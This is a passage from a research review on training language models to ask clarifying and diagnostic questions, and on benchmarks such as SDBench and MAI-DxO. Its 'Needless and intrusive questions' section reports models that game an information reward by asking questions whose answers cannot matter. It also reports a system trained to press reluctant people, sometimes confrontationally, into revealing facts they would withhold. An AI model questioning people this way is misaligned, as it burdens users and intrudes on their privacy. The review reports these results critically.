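4. The software adds a reward for the outcome. A correct guess earns 5 and any other question loses 1, with later turns counting slightly less.
5. GRPO compares the eight totals.

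After scaling, a continuation scores about 1.8 if its first question splits the possibilities evenly and it reaches the right answer on its third turn. It scores 0 if it opens the same way but never guesses correctly, and −1 if it never guesses correctly and its first question reveals nothing. A good question therefore raises the score even without a win.

In early trials, the models rarely named a specific target, so they had little chance of earning the reward for a correct guess. Hartmann and colleagues therefore left out the information reward for the first 20 of 40 rounds, which taught the models to guess, and then added it.

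The table gives the percentage of games won on two categories left out of training.

| Model | Targets | Before training | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Animals | 7.6 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
| 7B | Plants | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
| 14B | Animals | 35.0 | 39.2 | 26.4 |
| 14B | Plants | 11.8 | 13.6 | 21.0 |

Success more than doubled for the 7B model but rose only slightly for the 14B one. The trained models played as fast as the untrained ones, so they took less than a twenty-fifth as long to run as BED-LLM. That figure leaves out training, which uses BED-LLM's calculation many times over. The models' scores on three general tests changed by at most 0.2 points.

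In one game that Hartmann and colleagues selected, the target was a honey bee. The untrained 14B model learned that the animal was a herbivore living in groups, then spent most of its remaining turns on deer, pigs, sheep, horses, camels and other mammals. It never asked whether the animal was a mammal. The trained model asked that first and won in 11 turns.

However, the results don't show how much the information reward contributed, because the 7B model also learned to make specific guesses earlier and might have improved from that alone. Separating the two effects would require training a model on only the outcome reward for all 40 rounds, which Hartmann and colleagues leave to future work.

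### Using the answer that came back

Calculating expected information gain requires a list of hypotheses and a prediction for each one. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, use a simpler reward in their method, Delta-Belief-RL. During training the software knows the target, so it can check what probability $b_t$ the model gives to the target after each reply. The reward for the question is based on

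$$\log b_t-\log b_{t-1}$$

If the probability of "koala" rises from 1% to 4%, the question earns the logarithm of 4, whatever the other candidates were.

This reward is closely related to ASIG's. If the model's probabilities were accurate, the average of this quantity over many games would equal the expected information gain. In a single game it depends partly on luck, since a wild guess that happens to be right gets a large reward. Auzina and colleagues replace negative values with zero, because penalising temporary drops in probability made training less stable. They give the information reward a small weight, and training collapsed when the weight was 0.5 or more.

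*ECHO* (Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy, June 2026) can measure progress exactly because its training game has a complete list of possibilities. The model must identify a secret number by asking about properties such as whether it is even or divisible by three. The main reward for a question is the share of remaining numbers that the answer rules out, so a question whose answer cuts 40 numbers to 10 gets 0.75. *ECHO* also proves that a game's total reward is not enough to work out what each question was worth if two games can have the same total when one contains a good choice and the other a bad choice at the same turn.

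Both methods assign credit to each question by comparing it with those asked on the same turn of parallel games, instead of crediting every question in a game equally. The table shows the percentage of games won.

| Model and game | Before reinforcement learning | Credit for the whole game | Credit for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Twenty Questions | 10.0 | 16.5 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Twenty Questions | 13.3 | 24.4 | 33.7 |
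| Qwen2.5-1.5B, secret number | 8.0 | 14.7 | 45.3 |

The last row is the clearest evidence for giving credit by question, because Nath and colleagues used the same rewards in both training runs and changed only how they divided the credit. Questions that ruled nothing out fell from 39% of turns to 19%. The small model slightly outperformed Claude Sonnet 4.6, which won 43.1% without special training. In the Twenty Questions rows, Auzina and colleagues also added the belief reward, so some of the gain may come from that reward.

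Comparing the same turn in different games is still imperfect. By turn ten, one game may have two candidates left and another fifty, so the questioner faces a different problem in each. ASIG avoids this by comparing continuations from a single position.

### Learning when to ask

A model in a guessing game always has to ask something, but an assistant must also recognise when a request is already clear. CIGAsk, published in September 2026, uses separate rewards for deciding whether to ask and choosing what to ask.

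Suppose a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that lists different figures for 2018 and 2019. The useful question is which year the user means. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) rewards such questions by *counterfactual information gain*. A frozen copy of the model calculates the log probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply in the conversation, and the reward is based on the difference. A vague question such as "Could you provide more context?" earns little if the reply only repeats the request.

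The second reward depends on whether the researchers have labelled the request ambiguous:

| Request | Model asks | Model answers at once |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

On a test of questions about financial tables, the trained 7B model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. Its answers scored 0.795 out of 1 for word overlap with the correct answer, up from 0.581 after imitation training alone. When trained without the second reward, it asked for clarification on only 17% of ambiguous requests. When trained without the information reward, it still asked often, but its final answers were worse.

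When the model being trained judged its own questions, instead of a frozen copy judging them, the score fell to 0.607. Li, Wu and Meng attribute the drop to the standard of judgement shifting as the model changed, though they trained each version only once.

Most of the model's questions would be unnecessary, because only about 16% of requests in this dataset are ambiguous and the model asks a question on 26% of the clear ones. Out of 100 typical requests, it would ask questions on roughly 14 ambiguous requests and 22 clear ones.

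*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, November 2026) does better on this point. The researchers took detailed requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant and removed information from them, so they knew exactly what was missing. For example, "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points", with a note on what to focus on, might become "Help me work on this article".

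They used these requests to build branching conversations. At each point, a stronger model that could see the missing facts proposed several questions, and a simulated user answered them. If different questions led to the same set of known facts, the software merged those branches. It then scored each question by adding the number of new facts it uncovered, up to a limit, to the average result of the conversations that continued from there. Including that average is a form of lookahead, since it raises the score of questions that make later ones more useful. Because the researchers built the conversations in advance, training needed no simulated user.

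With this training, Qwen3.5-27B asked questions on 88% to 91% of vague requests, up from about 2%, and on only 5% of complete ones. The untrained model was much less selective when instructed to ask questions, asking on 38% to 47% of vague requests and 43% of complete ones.

Most of this improvement came from imitating the highest-scoring conversations, without comparing good and bad questions. A model trained this way asked questions on 82% to 86% of vague requests. Lookahead mainly helped the final answers, whose coverage of the user's needs fell by 0.06 to 0.07 without it.

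Better questions also explain only part of the improvement in the answers. When a request was vague only about its purpose, coverage rose from 0.49 to 0.64. But it rose about as much for complete requests, from 0.58 to 0.74, even though the model rarely asked anything about those. Training must therefore have improved how the model wrote its answers too. For the vaguest requests, coverage rose by 0.29, which is stronger evidence that asking helped.

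### Does practice at guessing games help in medicine?

Hartmann and colleagues tested their Twenty Questions models on MediQ with no medical training. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and its rate of committing to a wrong answer fell from 36.1% to 33.4%. The 14B model's accuracy barely changed, from 54.1% to 54.2%, and its rate of wrong commitments rose from 20.7% to 22.2%. These changes are too small to establish that the skill carried over. At best, the smaller model became slightly more careful about when to answer.

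Delta-Belief-RL carried over better than ordinary GRPO to tasks that resemble its training game. Auzina and colleagues trained models with each method on Twenty Questions alone. At the 4B size, the Delta-Belief-RL model did 12.6 percentage points better at guessing cities, 28.5 points better at solving murder mysteries, and 11.1 points better at customer service, where the agent had to find out which function of a product was broken and suggest a remedy. Like Twenty Questions, each of these tasks has a hidden fact that a cooperative answerer will help to reveal. The answerers were simulated.

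Zhang, Bao and colleagues' model also improved on new tasks, but it asked for clarification much less often than on the kind of vague request it was trained on, where it asked around 90% of the time. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, it asked 16% of the time, up from 1% before training. A Gemma model with the same training asked 34% of the time.

A plausible explanation is that models can learn general habits from a game, such as not repeating questions and following up on replies. But Twenty Questions doesn't teach them which symptom separates two diseases.

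Training directly on medical cases has produced larger gains. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *PCQC*, trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 cases. At each point in a consultation, the model proposes four questions, and a simulated patient with access to the full record answers them all. Only one question continues the conversation, but the model can learn from all four. A second, frozen model estimates how probable the correct diagnosis is after each answer, and the questions that raise that probability most receive the most credit.

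Across four sets of medical cases, average accuracy was 49.5% after imitation training, 58.7% with ordinary GRPO and 63.1% with credit for individual questions. The last model also asked fewer questions per case than the GRPO model (1.5 versus 2.3). On one of the four sets, though, the two were practically equal. Some of the gain over imitation may reflect better diagnosis rather than better questioning, because the model trained on both skills together.

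*ALFA* (2025) breaks a good clinical question into attributes, including clarity, whether the patient can answer it, medical accuracy and relevance to the diagnosis. It generates training examples based on these attributes and uses them to align the model. This can teach a model to avoid jargon, which none of the information rewards measures directly. But a clear, relevant question can still be worthless if its answer wouldn't change the treatment, so attributes work best alongside a measure of what the answer contributes.

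### Does training still help larger models?

ASIG's gain on animal games shrank from 13 percentage points with the 7B model to 4 with the 14B model. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that the larger model was already better at the task and had less room to improve. This explanation fits the animal games but not the plant games, where the 14B model won only 11.8% before training and 13.6% after. BED-LLM reached 21.0% on plants with the same model, so the model still had room to improve after training.

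Other methods show no such decline. CIGAsk improved the 7B model more than the 3B one, and Delta-Belief-RL's lead over ordinary GRPO was slightly larger at 4B than at 1.7B. Zhang, Bao and colleagues found large gains at 27B, but their model hardly ever asked questions before training.

None of these studies trained a model close to the size of the leading commercial ones. A small model can beat a much larger one at the task it was trained on, as when Auzina and colleagues' 4B model beat DeepSeek-V3.2 at Twenty Questions by 19 percentage points. But such comparisons don't show how much the larger model would gain from the same training.

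### Needless and intrusive questions

Rewarding a model for gaining information gives it an incentive to keep asking questions after it has enough information to act. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, measured this effect with simulated patients who might need a blood thinner. The model could ask about six findings before choosing a dose, and each question carried a penalty of 0.03. They varied the weight on a reward for reducing uncertainty, but left that reward out of the final score.

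| Weight on information | Questions per case | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 1.2 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | −0.091 |

The best possible plan used 3.0 questions on these cases. At a weight of 0.2, a typical informative question earned a reward of about 0.066 and a penalty of 0.03, so asking it raised the training reward even if the answer could not affect the dose. The value of information for such a question would have been zero. A weight of 0.1 brought the number of questions close to ideal, but the score was no better, so the model may have been asking the wrong questions or using the answers badly. Each row comes from one training run and 60 test cases.

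Rewarding only the outcome can cause the opposite problem. In a separate task about repeat prescriptions, Murphy and Saenz began with a model that had learned by imitation to ask 2.8 questions per case. Reinforcement learning on the outcome cut this to 1.3. The average score rose from 0.318 to 0.431, but the score on high-risk patients fell from 0.195 to 0.032. The size of that drop is uncertain because there were only seven high-risk patients.

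Several other designs also penalise long conversations. ASIG and Delta-Belief-RL penalise each turn, and *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* subtracts a penalty that grows with the conversation's length. ECHO penalises repeated questions and gives a bonus for finishing quickly. Even so, Nath and colleagues warn that their agents might ask people too many questions, because the agents were trained only with simulated answerers. CIGAsk penalises asking about a clear request, but in its main test a second or third question carries no extra penalty.

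A penalty on length doesn't prevent intrusive questions, because a question about sleep gets the same penalty as one about a criminal record or sexual history. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RPS*, trained a system to draw out facts that people would rather withhold. It plays a lawyer questioning simulated clients, who are based on Chinese criminal cases and told to hold back unfavourable details. On each turn, the system chooses from several styles of questioning, including a confrontational one. The reward depends on how much closer the system gets to the full set of facts.

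By the end of the conversation, the system had recovered more of the facts than any alternative tested. A defence lawyer may well need those facts. But the reward doesn't penalize pressing a reluctant person, and the same method could extract information from someone with good reason to keep it private. Wang and colleagues call for informed consent and for professionals to oversee the conversation.

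Zhang, Bao and colleagues reward the model only for facts that the final answer needs, which removes one incentive to pry. They also recommend that developers restrict what an assistant may ask, review questions on sensitive subjects and give users a clear way to decline.

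## Can AI work up a difficult medical case step by step?

AI can work up difficult cases step by step in simulations. The best systems start from two or three sentences about a patient, ask questions, order tests, and name the right disease in more than four out of five difficult published cases. Doctors working alone on such cases do much worse. But every patient in these simulations is a written record with a known answer, so the scores are weaker evidence of how the same systems would do in a clinic.

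### Early diagnostic programs

Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted set out the theory of computer-aided diagnosis in the journal *Science* in 1959. They proposed using logic to list the diseases that fit a patient's symptoms, probability to rank them, and scores for the possible outcomes to choose a treatment. In 1968, Anthony Gorry and Octo Barnett described a program that worked one step at a time. After each result, it updated the probability of every disease by Bayes' rule, then weighed the cost of another test against the harm of a misdiagnosis that the test might prevent.

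Pathfinder, which researchers began developing in the 1980s, helped pathologists identify lymph node diseases. Pathologists reported what they saw under the microscope, and the program used decision theory to suggest which feature to examine next.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) credits such programs with expert-level performance in their own fields. Few hospitals adopted them, partly because experts had to supply the probability of each finding in each disease. A program that covers 60 diseases and 100 findings needs 6,000 of these probabilities, even if we assume, unrealistically, that the findings don't influence one another. A language model can estimate them from its training text, including how often scurvy makes the gums bleed, so experts don't have to supply them. The estimates may be poor, but the model can make them for almost any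 disease.

### MediQ and what followed

MediQ, the 2024 benchmark mentioned earlier, tested whether language models could use this knowledge in conversation. It used multiple-choice questions from medical exams, but gave the model being tested, called the expert, only the opening facts of each case. A second model played the patient and used the rest of the record to answer the expert's questions. On each turn, the expert could choose an answer or abstain and ask for more information.

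As noted in the first section, simply telling models to ask questions made their answers worse. Results improved when the expert judged its own confidence in a separate step before answering, but the models still did better when they received the whole record at once. Part of the reason may be that the test lets models answer well over half of the cases without asking anything. They therefore have less to gain from a good question, and a confusing exchange can still lead them to abandon a right answer.

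A later study by Arya Rao and colleagues, described in HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), found that models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but did less well at the *differential diagnosis*, the list of diseases that could explain the findings so far. An agent that orders its own tests needs that list to choose them. Some developers have responded by training models on the whole diagnostic process. *DxDirector* (2026), for example, presents a model with 7 billion weights that starts from only a vague complaint.

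### Turning published cases into a test

MediQ's cases are a few sentences long, and the expert can question the patient but can't order tests. Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) is much harder. Nori and colleagues described it in a June 2025 preprint, and *Science* published a later version, with newer models and more cases, on October 22, 2026.

The main set is 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal chooses cases that are difficult and instructive. Each runs to several pages, but the asker sees only a short summary at first. In one case, a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever and failing lungs, with cloudy patches on his scans and an unusually high share of red cells in his blood. The asker can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

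The answerer is a language model called the *gatekeeper*, which has the full case file, including the diagnosis. It reveals a finding only if the asker requests it, and it refuses vague requests. To get a blood count, the asker has to order one by name instead of asking for "blood work".

Another model, the *judge*, scores the asker's diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because even a diagnosis that scores 4 would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged. In the preprint, the judge was OpenAI's o3, which also powered the best-scoring system, so it might have favoured diagnoses worded like its own. A check by Microsoft's physicians makes this unlikely. They graded 112 diagnoses, half from the system and half from doctors, and disagreed with the judge on only five. In four of those five, they thought the judge had been too strict.

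The benchmark also adds up what each work-up would cost. Software matches each test to a standard billing code and looks up the code in a large American health system's 2023 price list. A visit to the doctor costs $300 and covers any number of questions until the asker orders a test, so taking a thorough history before testing adds no cost. An asker that asks five questions, orders a scan, asks two more questions and orders a biopsy pays for two visits and two tests.

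Price poorly reflects some other burdens of testing. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would also have to consider risk, discomfort and delay. Judged by price alone, a cheap test that injures one patient in a hundred is better than an expensive one that injures nobody.

### Five doctors played by one model

Microsoft's own entry is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a run-time method in which a single model plays a panel of five doctors:

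- *Dr. Hypothesis* keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and revises their probabilities after each finding.
- *Dr. Test-Chooser* picks up to three tests per round that would best separate the leading candidates.
- *Dr. Challenger* looks for signs that the panel has settled on an answer too early, and proposes tests that could prove the favourite wrong.
- *Dr. Stewardship* suggests cheaper tests that would reveal as much, and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
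- *Dr. Checklist* makes sure that the names of the tests are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After debating, the panel asks questions, orders tests, or gives a diagnosis if it is confident enough. In some versions, it also sees the estimated cost of its tests and can cancel them.

These roles cover much the same ground as Gorry and Barnett's program, but the model writes down probabilities and judges for itself which test would separate the candidate diagnoses, instead of calculating this. Models that relied on their own judgement in this way did far worse than BED-LLM at Twenty Questions, so the panel might also improve if software did the arithmetic. The panel stops once it is confident enough in a diagnosis, regardless of the stakes.

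In one case from the preprint, a question replaced expensive tests. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected that an antibiotic had poisoned him, ordered a brain scan and a recording of his brain waves, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. From the first round, the panel considered poisons available in the hospital, and it asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it and a blood test confirmed it, for a total cost of $795.

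### The patient with scurvy

凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article about the *Science* paper, describes a case in which the decisive clues were already there. The patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and teeth that fell out. On its own, GPT-5 focused on nerve disorders, ordered one test after another and settled on a combination of causes that did not include the real one.

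MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with the patient's earlier gastric bypass surgery and a diet that rarely included fruit. It considered scurvy, ordered a vitamin C blood test, and confirmed the diagnosis.

Bayes' rule shows why the neglected symptoms matter so much. Suppose that, going by the weak legs alone, scurvy has a probability of 1%. Suppose also that 80% of patients with scurvy have bleeding gums and lose teeth, compared with 4% of patients whose legs are weak for another reason. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Taking the gums and teeth into account raises the probability of scurvy to

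$$\frac{0.01\times 0.80}{0.01\times 0.80+0.99\times 0.04}\approx 17\%$$

If 90% of patients with scurvy eat hardly any fruit, compared with 20% of the others, the patient's diet raises the probability of scurvy further, to about 48%. An agent that treats the gum symptoms as a separate dental problem never makes the first update, so it has little reason to ask about fruit and keeps choosing tests that distinguish one nerve disorder from another.

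Dr. Challenger's task is to catch this kind of mistake. 凤凰网 gives a hypothetical example in which the panel has explained the weak legs and the challenger points out that the bleeding gums remain unexplained. It does not report that the challenger raised scurvy in the real run. The panel differs from GPT-5 alone in several ways, including its running list of candidates, so measuring the challenger's contribution would require running the panel without it.

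Some broader evidence supports this explanation. When Nori and colleagues examined cases where o3 and the panel disagreed, o3 seemed to stick with its first diagnosis, while the panel often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and changed direction.

### What extra accuracy costs

The preprint and the *Science* version used different models and tested doctors under different conditions. The first table shows the preprint's results, in which every version of MAI-DxO ran on o3.

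| Preprint, June 2025 | Correct | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without reference materials | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians worked on only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI systems worked on all 304. This difference probably didn't favor the AI systems, since they tended to score higher on those 56 cases than on the full set.

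For the *Science* version, the press reports give these figures:

| *Science*, October 2026 | Correct | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without reference materials | about 22% | – |
| Physicians with textbooks and the internet | about 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5, no budget | 83.2% | $5,430 |

In both versions, the panel's largest effect on the strongest models was to lower their costs, because the models had been ordering many tests they did not need. With a budget, the panel was slightly more accurate than the model alone and cost less than a third as much.

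Microsoft's headline claims about accuracy and cost can mislead when they appear together. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced that MAI-DxO was right in up to 85% of cases and reached the right diagnosis more cost-effectively than physicians. But the version that scored 85.5% spent more than twice as much per case as the physicians. It was cheaper only per *correct* diagnosis, at about $8,400 compared with $14,900. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) similarly reports that work-ups cost less when the orchestrator designs them. In the second table, this is true of the version with a budget, but the version that scored 83.2% cost about $700 more per case than the physicians who could look things up.

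The last few points of accuracy are expensive. In the *Science* version, removing the budget raised the share of correct diagnoses from 80.9% to 83.2% and the cost by $3,189 per case. For 1,000 patients, that would mean 23 more correct diagnoses for about $3.2 million, or roughly $139,000 each. A health system might well pay that much to diagnose a curable disease that is fatal if untreated, but not for a diagnosis that wouldn't change the treatment. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because 2.3 percentage points of 304 cases is only seven cases.

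### How much comes from the panel?

Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying model. In the preprint, MAI-DxO raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points, and weaker models gained the most. The gains for o3 and o4-mini were small enough to be due to chance, although the savings were clear.

Results for newer models are less regular. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report on the *Science* paper, gives the scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 46.4% to almost 69%, still well below GPT-5's score alone. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, rose from 72% to almost 87%.

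GPT-5.5's gain is surprising because it started from a lower score than the older GPT-5. One possible reason is that, in the preprint, the models working alone received only a few lines of instructions, which told them how to ask questions and order tests and reminded them to gather enough information. A model can do badly with such a short prompt because, for example, it stops too early, and a longer prompt might correct that without a panel. The comparison therefore shows that MAI-DxO improves on a minimal prompt, but not that five separate roles are the best way to do so.

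### Emergency patients

The *Science* version adds 325 cases from an American emergency department and follows the same procedure with them. Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain on *SDBench*, the benchmark's public page, that these cases come from MIMIC, a collection of hospital records with the patients' identities removed, and read more like discharge summaries.

MAI-DxO was right in about 80% of these cases and physicians in about 47%. This gap of 33 percentage points is smaller than the 47-point gap on the journal cases between MAI-DxO and the physicians who could look things up. One would expect a smaller gap here if physicians found the journal cases hard partly because those cases were rare.

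The panel made almost no difference here. GPT-5 did about as well alone, at a similar cost, and GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it. Microsoft's researchers say that gains shrink as models approach the highest possible score, and that some records may not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis. But GPT-5 had room to improve, since GPT-5.5 did better on the same cases. Perhaps a challenger is less useful when the model's first impression is usually right.

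The test was a simulation, so the asker's choices affected nobody's care. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not establish what happens to patients. Still, it is closer to working up a case step by step than an emergency-department study that *Science* published in April 2026. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model in that study read records that others had assembled, found a history of lupus and correctly suspected that it explained the patient's condition.

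### Were the doctors at a disadvantage?

The 21 physicians in the preprint had a median of 12 years' experience, but all were generalists, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals, and each worked alone. In practice, a generalist who suspected an unusual cancer would refer the patient to a specialist, who would order the more advanced tests. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) raises the same objection to the *Science* results, because those physicians weren't specialists working together either.

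Nori and colleagues agree that no single doctor could be expected to master all these cases, but reply that language models combine a generalist's range with a specialist's depth. This doesn't settle whether the system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team, because the right comparison depends on the claim being made. For a remote clinic with no specialist, one generalist is a reasonable comparison. To show that the system is better than modern medicine at difficult diagnoses, Microsoft would have to test it against the teams that normally make them.

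Nori and colleagues also barred the first physicians from using search engines, language models or any other online source, because the published cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. This restriction was unusual, since doctors look things up all the time. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticised the "bold claims" that followed from the preprint's figures of 85.5% and 20%.

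The *Science* version largely answers this objection. Access to textbooks and the internet raised the physicians' score from about 22% to 36%, so the restriction had mattered, but MAI-DxO was still more than twice as accurate. If any of the searches turned up a published case, the 36% would overstate the physicians' ability.

Other features of the test may have held the doctors back. They typed their questions into a chat window and could not see or examine a patient. The preprint's physicians had no time limit, but they were told to complete as many cases as possible and spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. A doctor would probably think for longer about a real patient this puzzling.

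### Rare diseases and healthy people

American medical students learn to consider common conditions before rare ones. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asks whether MAI-DxO can diagnose rare conditions without being able to recognise common ones. The journal cases include some common conditions, such as pneumonia caused by Covid-19, but none of the patients is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so an agent could suspect serious illness in every patient without hurting its results.

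Nori and colleagues concede that they could not measure false alarms and do not know whether the gains extend to everyday illness. The system did well on the emergency cases, which are more ordinary, and this partly addresses these limitations. But according to Reuters, those cases come from a database of hospital admissions, so they leave out most of the people a doctor would examine and send home. For those people, the system would mainly need to recognise that the probability of disease is already below the testing threshold. A planned hospital study may provide evidence on this.

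### Invented test results

Askers often requested facts that the published case did not contain. At first, the gatekeeper replied that these were not available, but published cases include the tests that mattered, so this reply hinted that the asker was on the wrong track. It also discouraged sensible approaches that the original doctors had not taken. Nori and colleagues therefore changed the gatekeeper so that it invents a plausible result without saying so.

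Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, both real and invented. They flagged eight as possible problems and, after discussion, concluded that none had given away the diagnosis.

This review is good evidence against obvious leaks, but it can't show that the invented results are right, since nobody ran the tests. The gatekeeper knows the diagnosis and has to produce results consistent with it. Real results are often less tidy. A patient with scurvy may also have a slightly abnormal but unrelated thyroid test, and a doctor has to decide whether to pursue it. If the gatekeeper invents too few such distractions, the cases will be too easy for every asker, especially one that orders many tests. The gatekeeper also replies in clear clinical language, so an asker never has to interpret a vague or mistaken answer from a patient.

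A simple check would be to compare askers' scores on cases where they received many invented results and cases where they received few. The cases would differ in other ways too, but a large gap would be a warning that invented results may be affecting the scores.

### Could the models have seen the answers?

The journal's cases are behind a paywall, but some may still have been in the models' training data. A model that recognised a case could name the disease without any skill at choosing questions.

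To guard against this, Nori and colleagues held back the 56 cases from 2024 and 2025 while developing MAI-DxO. Most of these cases appeared after the training cutoffs of the preprint's models. The system did about as well on them as on the older cases, and its advantage over the models alone was also similar. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain the preprint's results.

That defence becomes weaker with each new model. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.5, all 56 cases had been in print for months, so its training data could include them or articles discussing them. Its score of 72% without the panel, lower than GPT-5's, suggests that it was not simply recalling the answers. But a model could remember a case only after the right findings come up, and a panel that asks more thorough questions would bring them up more often. Testing on cases published after a model's training data ends would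 rule this out.

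## Does AI questioning work with real patients?

In one Boston clinic, where a doctor watched every conversation, an AI interviewer took good medical histories from real patients. Nobody has yet shown that its questions lead to better care. When members of the public used ordinary chatbots to assess symptoms described to them, they did no better than people who used a search engine or their own knowledge.

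Real patients are harder to question than the simulated patients in most tests, which can look up any fact in their case files. Real patients rely on memory, may be frightened, embarrassed or worn out, and often don't know which facts matter. Someone with a terrible headache may describe the pain without mentioning that it began within seconds, a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. There is also no list of findings to show the AI what it has missed.

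Silence is therefore weaker evidence than a "no". Suppose a headache has a 5% chance of being such a bleed, and the pain starts suddenly in 80% of bleeds and 10% of other headaches. (These figures are invented.) If the asker raises the point and the patient says the pain came on slowly, the chance falls to 1.2%. Now suppose nobody asks, and only three in ten people with a sudden headache would think to mention it. A patient with a bleed then stays silent about it 76% of the time, and a patient with another headache 97% of the time, so the chance is

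$$\frac{0.05\times 0.76}{0.05\times 0.76+0.95\times 0.97}\approx 4.0\%$$

An asker that treats silence as a "no" would underestimate the danger more than threefold.

### People using chatbots on their own

People leave out important facts even when they have them in writing. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios, such as a persistent headache, and told them to imagine having the symptoms at home. Each person chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind the choice. The experiment, which ran from August to October 2024, randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use.

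The models did well when they received the whole scenario directly, but less well in conversation:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The people themselves then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one.

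These figures suggest that facts the model never asked for or the person never gave probably explain less than half of the total gap of about 60 percentage points. On average, the models lost 26 points between the full scenario and the conversation, and at least another 34 were lost between the conversation and the person's final answer. Missing facts would mainly affect the first loss, but they could also have contributed to the second if a model with half the facts made less convincing suggestions.

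Missing facts don't explain all of the first loss either. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one model gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but in the other nine they never did.

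The second loss came from how people used the replies. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. People's final lists were only slightly better, with 39% of conditions relevant, so people were not good at picking out the right suggestions.

Choosing the right care also mattered more than naming the condition, and the models were weak at this even when they had every fact. The models alone recommended the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using them chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group. Better questions could not have fixed all of this. When two people described a brain bleed in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

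When Bean and colleagues replaced the people with simulated patients, a relevant condition appeared in 60.7% of final answers. The simulated patients' scores also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hardest. A developer who tested a chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore overestimate how well it works with real people and focus on fixing the wrong scenarios.

The participants weren't ill, which could affect the results in either direction. A person in pain knows how it feels without reading about it, but may be too anxious to describe it clearly. The models are also old. Newer ones know more medicine but still often give advice before asking for the facts they need, as the 2026 tests by Handler and colleagues and by Hua and colleagues show (see the first section). Harvard Medical School also describes tests in which models often failed to ask the right questions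 about a patient's history and did worse in back-and-forth exchanges than when given summaries.

### An interviewer that leads the conversation

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) asks the patient questions instead of waiting for them to volunteer facts. In earlier trials with trained patient actors, it matched or outperformed primary care doctors at diagnosis. But the doctors had to type their questions, which they don't normally do, and the actors were following scripts and had no real illness to worry about.

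The first study of AMIE in a clinic ran from April to November 2025 at a large primary care practice in Boston, part of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults with a new complaint chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment, and their doctors received the transcript and a summary. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026 (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*).

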